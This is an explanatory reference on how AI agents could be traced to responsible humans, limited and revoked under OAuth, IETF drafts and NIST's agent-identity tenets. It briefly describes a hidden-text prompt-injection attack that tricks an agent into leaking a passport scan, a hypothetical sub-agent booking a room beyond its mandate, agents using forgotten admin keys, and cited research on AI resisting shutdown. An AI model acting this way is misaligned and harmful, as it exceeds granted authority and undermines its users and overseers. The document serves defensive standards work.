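# Tracing AI agents to a responsible human, limiting their authority and revoking it: what safety participants could ask of authentication standards

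## How an agent gets permission to act, and the four requirements

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on other systems, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying for a hotel room. To do any of this, it needs permission from someone, and the other system needs a way to check that permission. Engineers are now working out how existing methods of granting and checking permission should apply to agents. Much of the work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, and at the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains standards for logging in. Their choices will affect how much a hotel or a bank can find out about an agent that makes a request, and what anyone can do when the agent goes wrong.

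Both bodies take contributions from outside the companies that build these systems, so people who work on AI safety or for the public interest can take part. They could press for four requirements: a verifiable chain from the agent back to a responsible human, narrow authority that expires, prompt revocation, and an audit trail. What each would change depends on how software gets permission today.

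### OAuth in one pass

Before OAuth, a user who wanted a third-party service to fetch her data from another service had to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The third party had to store the password and got far too much access to her account. She could shut out one third party only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that works only for certain actions and for a limited time. Hardt's example is a printing service that collects a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without seeing her password.

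An agent can stand where the printing service stands. Ana asks a travel agent, here a piece of software, to book her a trip for under 800 euros. In OAuth's terms Ana is the user and the agent is the client. The hotel's booking service is the resource server, because it performs the action. An authorization server, which the booking service trusts, checks Ana's consent and issues the tokens. The steps are these:

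1. The agent sends Ana to the authorization server with a request for permission.
2. Ana logs in there and approves. The authorization server gives the agent a code that represents her approval, and her password never reaches the agent.
3. The agent presents the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to its request to the booking service.
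6. The booking service checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.

The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The agent's permission can therefore last for months even if each access token lasts only an hour.

Hardt left the inside of the access token open. It can be a reference that the booking service looks up, or it can carry the information itself under a signature. A common format for a token that carries its own information is the JSON Web Token, a signed set of named fields that engineers call claims. Ana's token, decoded, might contain this:

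```json
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent.example" },
  "scope": "hotels.search hotels.book",
  "exp": 1791396000
}
```

The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the person the token is about, and "act" (actor) identifies who is acting for her. The "scope" claim lists the permitted actions, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 18:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. A real token would usually also identify the server that issued it and the service that should accept it. The token does not include Ana's 800-euro limit. Each service defines what its scope strings mean, and a string such as "hotels.book" would normally permit a booking at any price.

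### Impersonation and delegation

The "act" claim comes from a later addition to OAuth. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a client can trade one token for another, and they separate two results of the trade. An agent that impersonates Ana holds a token that identifies only Ana, so the booking service has no means of telling the two apart. Under delegation the agent keeps an identity of its own, and the token names both parties. The difference shows up in the hotel's log:

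| | Claims in the token | Entry in the hotel's log |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | "sub": Ana | 14:02, room booked, user Ana |
| Delegation | "sub": Ana; "act": travel agent | 14:02, room booked, user Ana, acting party travel agent |

To obtain the delegated version, the agent sends the authorization server two tokens, one representing Ana and one representing itself. The server validates both and can then issue a token that names both. If the agent sends only Ana's token, the server can issue only a token that lets the agent impersonate her. Even when the agent sends both, Jones and colleagues let the authorization server's policy determine whether the new token names the agent.

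Jones and colleagues note that an authorization server can limit an impersonating token to a few actions, a short time or a single use. Even then, the hotel cannot tell the agent's actions from Ana's, so if Ana says that she never booked the room, the hotel's log cannot settle the dispute. The authorization server may know that it issued the token to an agent, but Jones and colleagues do not require anyone in the system to know this.

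Services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation. Only 21.9% of organisations treat their own agents as separate identities, according to a figure cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The others run them on shared API keys (fixed secret strings that open an account to whoever has them) or on a person's credentials. Some agents use no access token because they operate a web browser, clicking as a person would. Bot signatures are meant for that case, and they show a website whose automated client sent a request.

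### What could go wrong with Ana's hotel

Now suppose Ana's travel agent hands the hotel search to a sub-agent run by another company. The sub-agent calls the hotel's booking service and books a non-refundable room for 1,150 euros, although it was only asked to search.

Ana, the hotel and both companies will want to know who is responsible. If the travel agent passed its own token to the sub-agent, the hotel's log names the travel agent, which never contacted the hotel, and omits the company whose software made the booking. The verifiable chain requirement is that the hotel can trace the authority from the sub-agent through the travel agent to a responsible human, and can check each link without relying on the sub-agent's word. South describes this as a need to verify the whole delegation path cryptographically, including where it crosses between organisations. Jones and colleagues let nested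 "act" claims list earlier actors, but the list alone does not prove that each handover took place.

The next dispute will be over what Ana allowed, and until when. She allowed a trip for under 800 euros. The travel agent needed to pass on only the power to search, and a token limited to "hotels.search" would have stopped the booking regardless of the output of the sub-agent's model. Limiting authority this way depends on attenuation, the rule that authority can shrink as one agent passes it to another but can never grow. Expiry limits how long a token can be misused. A sub-agent that needs ten minutes for a search doesn't need a token that works until the evening.

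Ana may also notice early that something is wrong and withdraw her permission from the travel agent. Whether the sub-agent also stops depends on details she cannot see. A booking service that checks a signed token itself, without asking the authorization server, will keep accepting it until it expires. A token that the sub-agent obtained by exchange may also remain valid after the original token is cancelled, since Jones and colleagues let each implementation decide how to spread revocations. South calls revocation along such chains largely unsolved. The requirement of prompt revocation is that a withdrawal reaches everyone who holds authority derived from Ana's within a time fixed in advance.

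If the parties dispute the money, they need evidence of what happened. A token is poor evidence because nobody has to keep it after it expires, and because it shows what the agent was allowed to do, not what it did. An audit record would have to show that Ana set a limit of 800 euros, that the travel agent passed on a search, and that the sub-agent made a booking. At least three organisations hold those facts, and two of them have an interest in the outcome, so the record must be one that an outsider can check. This requirement depends on the first, because a log that names only Ana is of little use however carefully the hotel preserves it.

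### Who the "responsible human" is

The phrase can refer to three different people or bodies, and in Ana's case they would give three different answers.

Ana is the user. Tokens already have a field for the user, and she is the person to ask whether the agent had permission. But she has no control over the sub-agent and may not know it exists, so if the chain ends with her, the blame may fall on the party least able to prevent the error.

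The operator is the company or developer that runs an agent, and Ana's trip involves two. Operators matter for liability. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents have no legal personhood and that their authority has to trace back to a human or organisation with legal standing. An operator is often a company, so tracing an agent to its operator may identify a company that can be sued but not a human. Even the company may be untraceable. South describes a registration method, used with a popular protocol for connecting agents to tools, that lets a client enrol with a server automatically and get credentials with no link to a real developer or organisation. A token can then contain a valid "act" claim that can't be traced to an operator.

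Inside a company, the responsible human can be a named owner, an employee who answers for a particular agent and can switch it off. South mentions a proposed extension to SCIM, a protocol companies use to create and remove staff accounts automatically. The extension would give each agent its own entry listing its owners. Owners change jobs, so the entry stays accurate only if the company updates it. Still, the owner is the most useful of the three to reach for someone at the hotel who wants the sub-agent to stop tonight.

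Some agents have no user in this sense. Hardt already allows a client to obtain a token on its own behalf, as a nightly maintenance agent might. Such an agent may identify itself through a workload identity, which is a cryptographic identity for running software. Only the operator and the owner can then answer for the agent. If a standard required only "a responsible human", each implementer could choose whichever meaning was easiest to implement. For an agent that has a user, they would probably choose the user, because the token already names her.

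### How a requirement enters a standard

A proposal at the IETF starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may write and which expires if nobody changes it for six months. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, states that Internet-Drafts "have no official standards status whatsoever". An Internet-Draft about agents may therefore represent only one engineer's opinion, even if its cover page looks official.

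A draft carries more weight once a working group adopts it. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) says that groups most often begin a document by adopting an existing text and developing it from there. Adopted drafts have file names that begin with "draft-ietf-" and the name of the group, according to the IETF's *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs* (2020). *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), which proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors, had a name that began with "draft-mcguinness-" when he submitted it, so it was still his own proposal at that point.

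Adoption and later substantive changes both need the group's rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that this depends on whether the group has addressed each objection, not on a majority vote. The group can address an objection without giving the objector what they want. Resnick holds that a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus, and that the reverse might. Participants in a meeting may hum to show which way they lean, so that nobody can count votes. A newcomer with a sound technical argument about safety can therefore hold up a text that a large majority likes. However, a long list of signatures from outside carries little weight, and the group may answer a safety concern and go ahead.

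A text that gets through the working group goes to the wider IETF and then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group. If the Steering Group approves it, it becomes a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the standards track. Salz and Bradner note that this usually doesn't require a working implementation, though having one is a strong argument for approval. Following internet standards is voluntary, so a requirement in one binds only those who want to claim to conform.

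How firmly a standard binds implementers depends on a few capitalized words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD, or RECOMMENDED, allows exceptions for valid reasons that the implementer has understood and weighed. MAY, or OPTIONAL, leaves the choice to each vendor. In the token exchange standard, Jones and colleagues make it OPTIONAL for a client to send the token that identifies the agent, and they only RECOMMEND that the server tell the client how long a new token will last. An implementer can therefore conform to the standard without using the means of delegation it has always included.

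Safety participants could therefore ask, among other things, for a stronger word for a feature that already exists. They would have to argue for it on the IETF's terms. Bradner wanted MUST used sparingly, and only where systems need it to work together or "to limit behavior which has potential for causing harm". The second ground seems to suit safety arguments, but his example of harm is a computer that resends data too often, and a working group may not agree that an unauthorised hotel booking is comparable. Bradner also rules out using MUST to impose a particular method where interoperability does not need it. A proposal is easier to defend if it specifies what the hotel must be able to verify and lets implementers choose how.

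Later sections offer sample wording for the requirements. It is marked as this reference's own, and no working group has adopted it.

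## Who has asked for these requirements, from research papers to NIST's ten tenets

Others have already asked for the four requirements that safety participants would bring to a working group. Academic researchers argued for agent identity in 2024 and 2025, and the OpenID Foundation published a list of gaps in October 2025. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out ten design tenets for systems that manage agent identity. All three want services to be able to tell an agent from its user, but they give less detail about revocation and mean different things by an audit trail.

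### The research case

In 2024 Alan Chan and co-authors proposed IDs for AI systems, so that other parties could identify a particular instance of an agent. An ID of this kind tells a hotel which agent is calling, but not whether anyone gave that agent permission to book a room. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, built on proposals like this one, and Chan was among the co-authors. They wanted a service to be able to verify three things:

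1. The party making the request is an AI agent.
2. The agent is acting for a specific human user.
3. The agent has the permissions it needs for the action.

South and colleagues propose that the user issue a delegation credential with a cryptographic signature that the service can check. The credential contains the agent's unique identity and properties, its permissions and the context in which they apply, and some information about the user. It could also list the agent's known weaknesses. They would build this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, so services could keep most of their existing systems.

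Their safety argument starts with how people limit agents now. A user can write a budget into the prompt, and the company that deploys the agent can block certain websites, but neither limit is passed on to the service the agent uses. If Ana pastes her card number into the prompt and asks the agent to keep to 800 euros, she depends on the model obeying her and on nobody tricking it. South and colleagues propose that the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit.

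In another of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it access to everything the doctor could see. The agent can read only text, so it leaves out a specialist's video assessment and writes a diagnosis with a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review. This goes further than the four requirements, because the portal would need information about what the agent cannot do as well as what it is allowed to do.

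Agents would also verify whom other agents represent. A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent would check each other this way when settling a claim, so that a third agent could not submit false claims in the hospital's name. Ana's travel agent could use the same check on its sub-agent.

The argument depends on agents presenting their credentials. An agent that has Ana's password can log in as Ana without presenting any credentials of its own, so a service that wants to keep such agents out needs another way to tell people from software. South and colleagues suggest combining their scheme with credentials that prove a user is a real person, but the service would still have to require them.

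The argument also assumes that the link to a human identifies a real person. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account, a stronger digital identity or an account inside an organisation. An employer can usually find the person behind a staff account, but anyone can open an email account under a false name, so a credential could pass the second check and still not lead the hotel to a responsible human. Even a perfect link would lead only to Ana, not to the sub-agent's operator.

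They define auditability as the ability of all parties to inspect credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. This would help the hotel show that Ana's permission was genuine, but it would not provide a record of what the sub-agent did.

### The OpenID Foundation's list of gaps

South was also lead editor of the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 whitepaper, written for the engineers, company security teams and consumer platform managers who would have to build such a system. The whitepaper is more cautious than the research paper about what already exists. According to the whitepaper, OAuth works well when an agent and its tools belong to one organisation and the user is present while the agent works. It may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work alone for long periods or serve several people at once.

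Several of the gaps affect the verifiable chain. No popular protocol supports an agent that a team shares, for example in a chat channel whose members have different permissions, so it is unclear whose authority the agent is using at any moment. Another gap affects the many agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to data and software. The agent proves its identity to an MCP server, which then makes its own request to the final tool, such as a customer database. MCP does not fully standardise this second step, and companies often build their own version, so the database may have no reliable way to identify the agent or user that started the request.

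An agent's authority is hard to keep narrow because the agent works flexibly and nobody can list in advance everything it will need. If the user grants broad permission at the start, the agent holds more authority than the task requires, and if it asks every time, the user will start approving requests by reflex. Token limits don't constrain agents that operate a web browser, because these agents bypass the controls services place on their APIs.

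The authors want companies to be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly if they are compromised or no longer needed. They also ask for logs of every authentication event, tied if possible to the specific permission involved. Such a log would show that the sub-agent signed in at 14:02, but not necessarily that it booked a room.

The title page lists 21 authors, three of whom had also worked on the January paper. They worked with the Foundation's community group on AI identity and with Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. WorkOS, a company that sells login software to businesses, supported the time South needed to finish. The lists of authors and contributors don't include employers, so readers can't tell from them whether a consumer organisation took part. A safety group that wants to cite the whitepaper as evidence of public-interest support would need to establish such support separately.

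In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation's community group described the same problem to NIST, saying that agent systems and users expect fine-grained answers from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

### NIST's questions and the replies

NIST has no power over the IETF, but it can influence what companies buy and build. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working demonstrations with commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February 2026 it proposed such a project for agents in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Much of the paper consists of questions about how AI agents differ from other software agents, how a company might identify them, and which standards exist or need to change. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization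 controls for AI agents* reports further questions about issuing and revoking credentials and giving agents the least access they need. NIST (2026) also invited comments on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot later deny an action it took. All four requirements appear in the concept paper as subjects for discussion.

*Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project does not aim to identify or manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. This limit matters for Ana because, to the hotel, the sub-agent is an outside agent from a company it has never dealt with. NIST began with the easier case, in which a company controls both the agents and the systems they use.

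Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said NIST received about 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) describes more than 600 formal responses from across industry. NIST decided early on to look at consumer uses as well as company ones, which brings the project closer to Ana's situation.

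Respondents disagreed about whether to extend existing standards or replace them, and Galluzzo said that more of them wanted to extend. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company working on a replacement, made the case for replacing them under a post on NIST's *Back to the Future* page. The commenter argued that a service that accepts an outside agent also has to trust the infrastructure, staff and key management of whoever runs it. When that agent calls another company's agent, the service has to trust a second set of people as well. This is a fair description of the hotel's position, but Hushmesh would benefit if the standards were replaced, and a proposal that extends OAuth will find more supporters.

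In that post, which NIST published in August 2026, Galluzzo and his colleague Bill Fisher describe the problems they see. People give their own passwords to agents. Developers give agents long-lived keys and leave them in configuration files and logs. Others run an agent on their own computer under their own account, so it can do everything they can. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn against relying too heavily on human approval, because users get tired of being asked.

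They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". Allowing a "system" makes this weaker than requiring a chain to a responsible human. A company could comply by binding its agent to another piece of software, and the hotel would still have no one to call.

Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that an agent with strictly limited permission may gain more access than anyone gave it by exploiting a vulnerability or finding credentials that somebody forgot to remove. For example, a token that permits only a hotel search does not stop an agent from using an administrator's key it has found in a log file. Limiting an agent's authority therefore requires removing old keys as well as issuing narrow tokens, and a standard for tokens can do little about the keys.

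### The ten tenets

NIST published its ten tenets on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The tenets cover both company and consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST now writes "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. The same article summarises the tenets in one paragraph without numbering them. The table splits that paragraph into eight demands, which do not match the ten tenets one to one, and lists them beside the state of the standards in NIST's August post.

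| What NIST asks for | Requirement it supports | State of the standards in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for | Verifiable chain | Usable mechanisms exist inside companies; work for consumers is at an early stage |
| Others can trace the agent to whoever launched it | Verifiable chain | Engineers are still working on ways to carry this information from one agent to the next |
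| Access is minimal | Narrow authority | An OAuth extension already allows detailed permissions; shrinking them along a chain is still in development |
| Access is temporary | Expiry | Companies can issue tightly limited tokens today, but many use long-lived ones |
| Someone can revoke access | Prompt revocation | The post does not discuss it |
| Humans come in when the stakes rise | Narrow authority, in part | Standards may not exist |
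| A separate policy decides what the agent may do, whatever the agent decides to try | Narrow authority | A specification exists for asking an outside policy service |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | Audit trail | The post does not discuss a record format |

Separating policy from the agent's own decisions matters most when someone has deceived the agent. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text that tells Ana's travel agent to send her passport scan to a stranger. The agent has legitimate access to the scan, and the attacker exploits that access by tricking the agent, which engineers call a confused deputy attack. If the model's judgement is the only safeguard, tricking the model is enough to get the scan. A fixed rule outside the model that allows passport scans to go only to the hotel Ana has booked would block the attempt. According to Biometric Update,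 NIST thinks that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping such an attack takes separating policy from the agent's decisions, together with delegation, minimal access and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

Two of the demands are open to argument. "Whoever launched it" could mean Ana, the company that runs the travel agent or, for the sub-agent, the travel agent itself. A working group that copied the phrase would still have to choose, and safety participants could ask it to require the operator's name alongside the user's. The other demand, a tamper-evident audit record, protects Ana against an agent that alters the record later, because the changes would show. But making the record tamper-evident does not oblige the company that holds it to show it to her.

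NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its project aims to close the gap. Biometric Update does not report which tenets are not fully met. Based on the August post, the largest gaps seem to be in tracing authority across several agents, in consumer uses and in deciding when to require human approval.

Revocation may belong on that list too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, including some from civil society. Participants discussed why a compromised agent is hard to contain. It can reach many tools and connected services, so cutting off one machine may not stop it. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention, along with containment that follows the agent's permissions. Participants also wanted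 better traceability across agents and better preservation of evidence, partly because a model can behave differently the second time, so investigators cannot simply rerun an incident.

The project will end with a practice guide that includes example systems from NIST's laboratory. The guide will show companies how to build such systems but won't require them to. It may help at the IETF, where a working example strengthens a proposal, and NIST intends to share what it learns with standards bodies. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis, so a safety group that missed the April deadline can still send some.

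### What safety and public-interest groups told NIST

A few safety and policy groups have made submissions to NIST, and there may be others among the more than 600 responses. Some of these groups were answering a separate request from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about the security of agents in general.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, argued there that threats to agents differ in kind from threats to ordinary software. It cited work by Palisade Research on AI systems that resist shutdown. That work is relevant to revocation because a service can stop accepting a token without the agent's cooperation. Hayum, Egan and Withers, of the think tank CNAS, pointed to the loss of human oversight as agents work for longer and increasingly deal with each other. Their concern applies to Ana's sub-agent, which she never saw.

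The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) responded to the concept paper itself but asked for something other than the four requirements. The group argued that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified information about how safely it behaves. It wanted agents to pass a behavioural safety certification before acting in sensitive settings, and it wanted that certification linked to insurance. A certificate might have kept a careless sub-agent away from the hotel. But people would have to agree on the tests, and the certificate would not tell the hotel who had authorised a particular booking. Adding a field that refers to a certificate would be easier than settling what the certificate should mean, so it would be a mistake to delay the four requirements until that is settled.

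Security and identity groups have also made requests to NIST. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that the Better Identity Coalition wants any discussion of agent security to begin with identity. The comments also urge NIST to develop standards early, revise them often and keep them technology-neutral. Safety participants could support all these requests, but they don't establish who the responsible human is.

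### When governments ask

States have their own reasons to want agents to be identifiable. China has a standard for connecting agents to one another, and Estonia has a plan for agent identity. A government might want to know which agents use its public services, to make different companies' agents work together, or to supervise what people do through them. The same chain from agent to human could serve each of these purposes, as well as help the hotel find out whom to call. Safety participants who ask for a verifiable chain should therefore also say who may follow it and when. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after an IETF meeting that included a session on a proposed group for auditing agents, Flanagan (2026) asks what identification means for the people whom agents act for.

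The main demands compare as follows. None of the entries on revocation gives a time limit, so no one could test whether a revocation was "prompt".

| Who asks | Verifiable chain | Narrow authority that expires | Prompt revocation | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, January 2025 | Firm demand, ending with the user | Firm demand for explicit limits | Not among the three checks | Proof that nobody altered the credentials |
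| South, for the OpenID Foundation, October 2025 | Firm demand that delegation replace impersonation | Supports it, but finds it hard to combine with flexible agents | Wants it, and calls it largely unsolved along chains | Logs of authentication events |
| NCCoE concept paper, February 2026 | Asks how | Asks how | Asks how | Asks how |
| NIST workshop, in ExecutiveGov's account, May 2026 | Discussed traceability across agents | Recommended containment that follows permissions | Area needing attention | Recommended better preservation of evidence |
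| NIST tenets, in Biometric Update's summary, October 2026 | Design principle, ending with whoever launched the agent | Design principle | Design principle | Design principle: tamper-evident, and beyond the agent's reach |

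## OAuth drafts that name both the user and the agent

Token exchange can already produce a token that names both Ana and her agent, but the agent must start with a token that represents Ana, and the standard does not explain how the agent gets it. The standard also has no step where Ana sees which agent she is authorising. Two engineers at WSO2, a company that makes identity software, proposed such a step in 2025. Later drafts cover a harder case, where the first agent hands work to a second agent at another company.

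### Asking Ana about a particular agent

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), usually called the On-Behalf-Of draft, separates the agent from the app that Ana uses. The client is the travel app on Ana's phone, rather than the travel agent as in the simple account of OAuth. The agent is separate software with its own identifier and credentials. One app may offer several agents, so a hotel that knows only the app can't tell which agent booked a room.

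Suppose the app has a token for searching hotels, and the agent now wants to book one.

1. The agent tells the app that it needs to act for Ana and supplies its identifier, "travel-agent.example".
2. The app attempts the booking. The booking service refuses because the token covers only searches, and it replies with an error that lists the missing permission. Engineers call this reply a challenge.
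3. The app sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. Besides the usual details, the request contains a new field, "requested_actor", which holds the agent's identifier.
4. The authorization server checks that it recognises the agent. It shows Ana a screen with the app, the agent and the permissions, and she approves.
5. The authorization server sends the app a code that works once and expires quickly. It links the code to Ana, the app and this agent.
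6. The app returns the code with an "actor_token", a credential that proves the agent's identity.
7. The authorization server checks that the actor token belongs to the agent Ana approved.
8. If it does, the server issues an access token with Ana in "sub", the agent in "act" and the app in a third claim. The app tries the booking again.

The main protection is the check in step 7, which stops an app from asking Ana to approve a well-known agent and then collecting a token for a different one.

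But the check is only useful if Ana saw the agent's name in step 4, and the draft doesn't require that. Senarath and Dissanayaka describe a consent screen in their overview, but their detailed rules say that the server MAY display one and that the screen SHOULD identify the agent. A server could follow the rules and issue a token for an agent Ana has never heard of. It might also skip the screen for a fair reason, such as that she approved the same agent yesterday. The hotel can't tell whether she saw a screen, because the token looks the same either way.

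The hotel also learns little about the agent. It can tell the agent from Ana but might not know which company runs it. The authorization server has to recognise the agent, but the draft does not specify what the server must know about it, and how the agent gets its actor token is outside the draft's scope. The identifier in the sample token is "actor-finance-v1", which does not name a company.

Senarath (2025) published the first version alone in May, under the same title. The August version differs in several ways:

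| | May 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Field for the agent's identifier | "requested_agent" | "requested_actor" |
| Agent's own credential | "agent_token" | "actor_token" |
| How to request the access token | A new type of request, made for agents | OAuth's standard request with one extra field |
| Role of the service's refusal | Not part of the flow | Can start the request for consent |
| Label in the sample token showing that the actor is an agent | Present | Absent |
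| Revocation | Lists five events that could trigger it and requires a way to check | Requires the service to check, without the list |

Most of these changes bring the draft closer to existing OAuth, which makes it easier to add to servers that companies already run. Two of them matter for safety. Without the label, a hotel can't tell from the sample token whether the actor is an AI agent or ordinary software. An implementer who reads only the August version also won't see the list of events that could trigger revocation, which included Ana withdrawing her consent and someone disabling the agent's identity.

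The draft expired in February 2026, six months after its last revision. The IETF's status page lists it as an individual draft and gives no reason for the lapse (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025; the page uses Senarath's first name). Drafts lapse automatically, so the expiry doesn't mean that the OAuth working group considered and rejected the idea.

### Adding the sub-agent

Ana's trip involved a second agent, here called "hotel-finder.example". The token exchange standard has a way to record both, which is to put one "act" claim inside another:

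```json
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-finder.example",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent.example" }
  },
  "scope": "hotels.search"
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the agent making the request now, and the inner one identifies the agent that handed over the work. The hotel finder gets this token from the server in exchange for the travel agent's token and proof of its own identity. The server names the hotel finder in a new outer claim and places the old claim inside it, and a third agent would add another layer.

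Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the user and the current actor. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe the earlier actors, named in the inner layers, as "informational only" under this rule. There is a sensible case for the rule, because the evidence behind an inner name is weaker and a hotel that gave better access to any request with a trusted company somewhere in its history would be easy to fool.

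The rule also applies to refusals. Suppose the hotel has stopped dealing with the travel agent after a run of false bookings. If the travel agent then works through the hotel finder, its name moves to the inner claim, which the hotel is not allowed to use as a reason to refuse the booking.

Traceability also suffers because no decision depends on the inner names. If one of them is wrong or missing, the booking still goes through, and the mistake may be discovered only when someone investigates a dispute months later.

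### What the hotel has to trust

When the two agents and the hotel belong to different companies, the travel company's authorization server usually signs a statement about Ana and her agent. The hotel's authorization server checks that statement and issues a new token for the booking service, copying the chain into it. The booking service then checks one signature, from its own company's server.

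That signature shows that nobody has changed the token since the hotel's server issued it, but not that the chain is true. For that, the hotel has to trust its own server to have copied the chain correctly and the travel company's server to have identified the agent and confirmed Ana's permission. McGuinness states this weakness in his Actor Profile: an inner entry is "endorsed only by the outer token issuer's signature".

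A dishonest agent can't edit a signed token without invalidating the signature. But a dishonest or compromised authorization server could leave an agent out of the chain, name another company's agent, or claim that Ana's agent made a handover that never happened. The hotel would still receive a token with a valid signature.

An agent can also be missing from the chain even if nobody alters it. If the travel agent shares its token with the hotel finder, no server learns that the hotel finder is involved. A server can make this harder by linking the token to a cryptographic key that only the travel agent holds, so that the hotel finder can't use the token without the key. McGuinness recommends that services require proof that the sender holds such a key. The travel agent could still take instructions from a hidden agent and send the requests itself, and no token would show this.

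Even Ana's identifier may change. The hotel might know her as "guest-4471", and its server may put that in the token. McGuinness's profile allows this if the server has grounds to believe that both identifiers belong to the same person, but it provides no proof that a third party could check. An investigator who starts with "guest-4471" would have to ask the company that changed the identifier.

### The Actor Profile

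McGuinness's April 2026 draft keeps nested "act" claims and makes the contents more consistent. Under his profile, the main part of Ana's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotel.example",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "sub_profile": "user",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-finder.example",
    "iss": "https://login.finder.example",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
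      "sub": "travel-agent.example",
      "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" (issuer) claim at the top identifies the server that issued the token. Inside "act", it identifies the naming system that the agent's identifier belongs to. Two companies might each have an agent called "booking-7", and the hotel needs both the issuer and the identifier to tell them apart. The inner "iss" is REQUIRED and gives the hotel a starting point for inquiries, though it may lead only to a login server and not to a company with a legal name. The "sub_profile" claim restores the kind of label that the WSO2 engineers dropped, but McGuinness only recommends it.

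McGuinness's rules for authorization servers go further than the token exchange standard. A server that adds an agent to a chain must keep the whole earlier chain unchanged or refuse the request. Each server must set a maximum chain length and reject longer chains instead of shortening them. McGuinness recommends that servers working across companies support chains of at least four agents. By default, a server must reject a grant in which an agent vouches for itself.

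The profile separates Ana's rights from the agent's right to use them. A hotel booking service that checks only whether Ana may book a room could accept a request from any agent that presents a token with her name in it. McGuinness recommends that the service check whether this particular agent may act for this particular user. He leaves that decision to each company's policy or to agreements between companies, so two hotels could follow the profile and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

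He also acknowledges that some companies will use earlier actors in access decisions, but calls such policies generally less reliable. This seems looser than the rule in the token exchange standard, which he otherwise leaves in force. A working group would need to decide whether the hotel may refuse a booking because of the travel agent's name in the inner claim.

Two optional companion drafts address the weak evidence for earlier steps. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) adds signed receipts to the token that record which issuer added each agent. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has each agent sign its own part in the handover and the target it authorised. These proofs form a hash chain: each contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a missing proof would be detectable. With hop proofs, the hotel could check the travel agent's own signature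 instead of relying on a server's record of the handover. The hotel would need to get the travel agent's verification key from a source it already trusts, which is hard for a small hotel that deals with hundreds of unfamiliar agents.

### ID-JAG and the company login

Most of these drafts are individual proposals, but the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), by Aaron Parecki, McGuinness and Brian Campbell, is a working group draft. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a fourth revision dated 21 May 2026.

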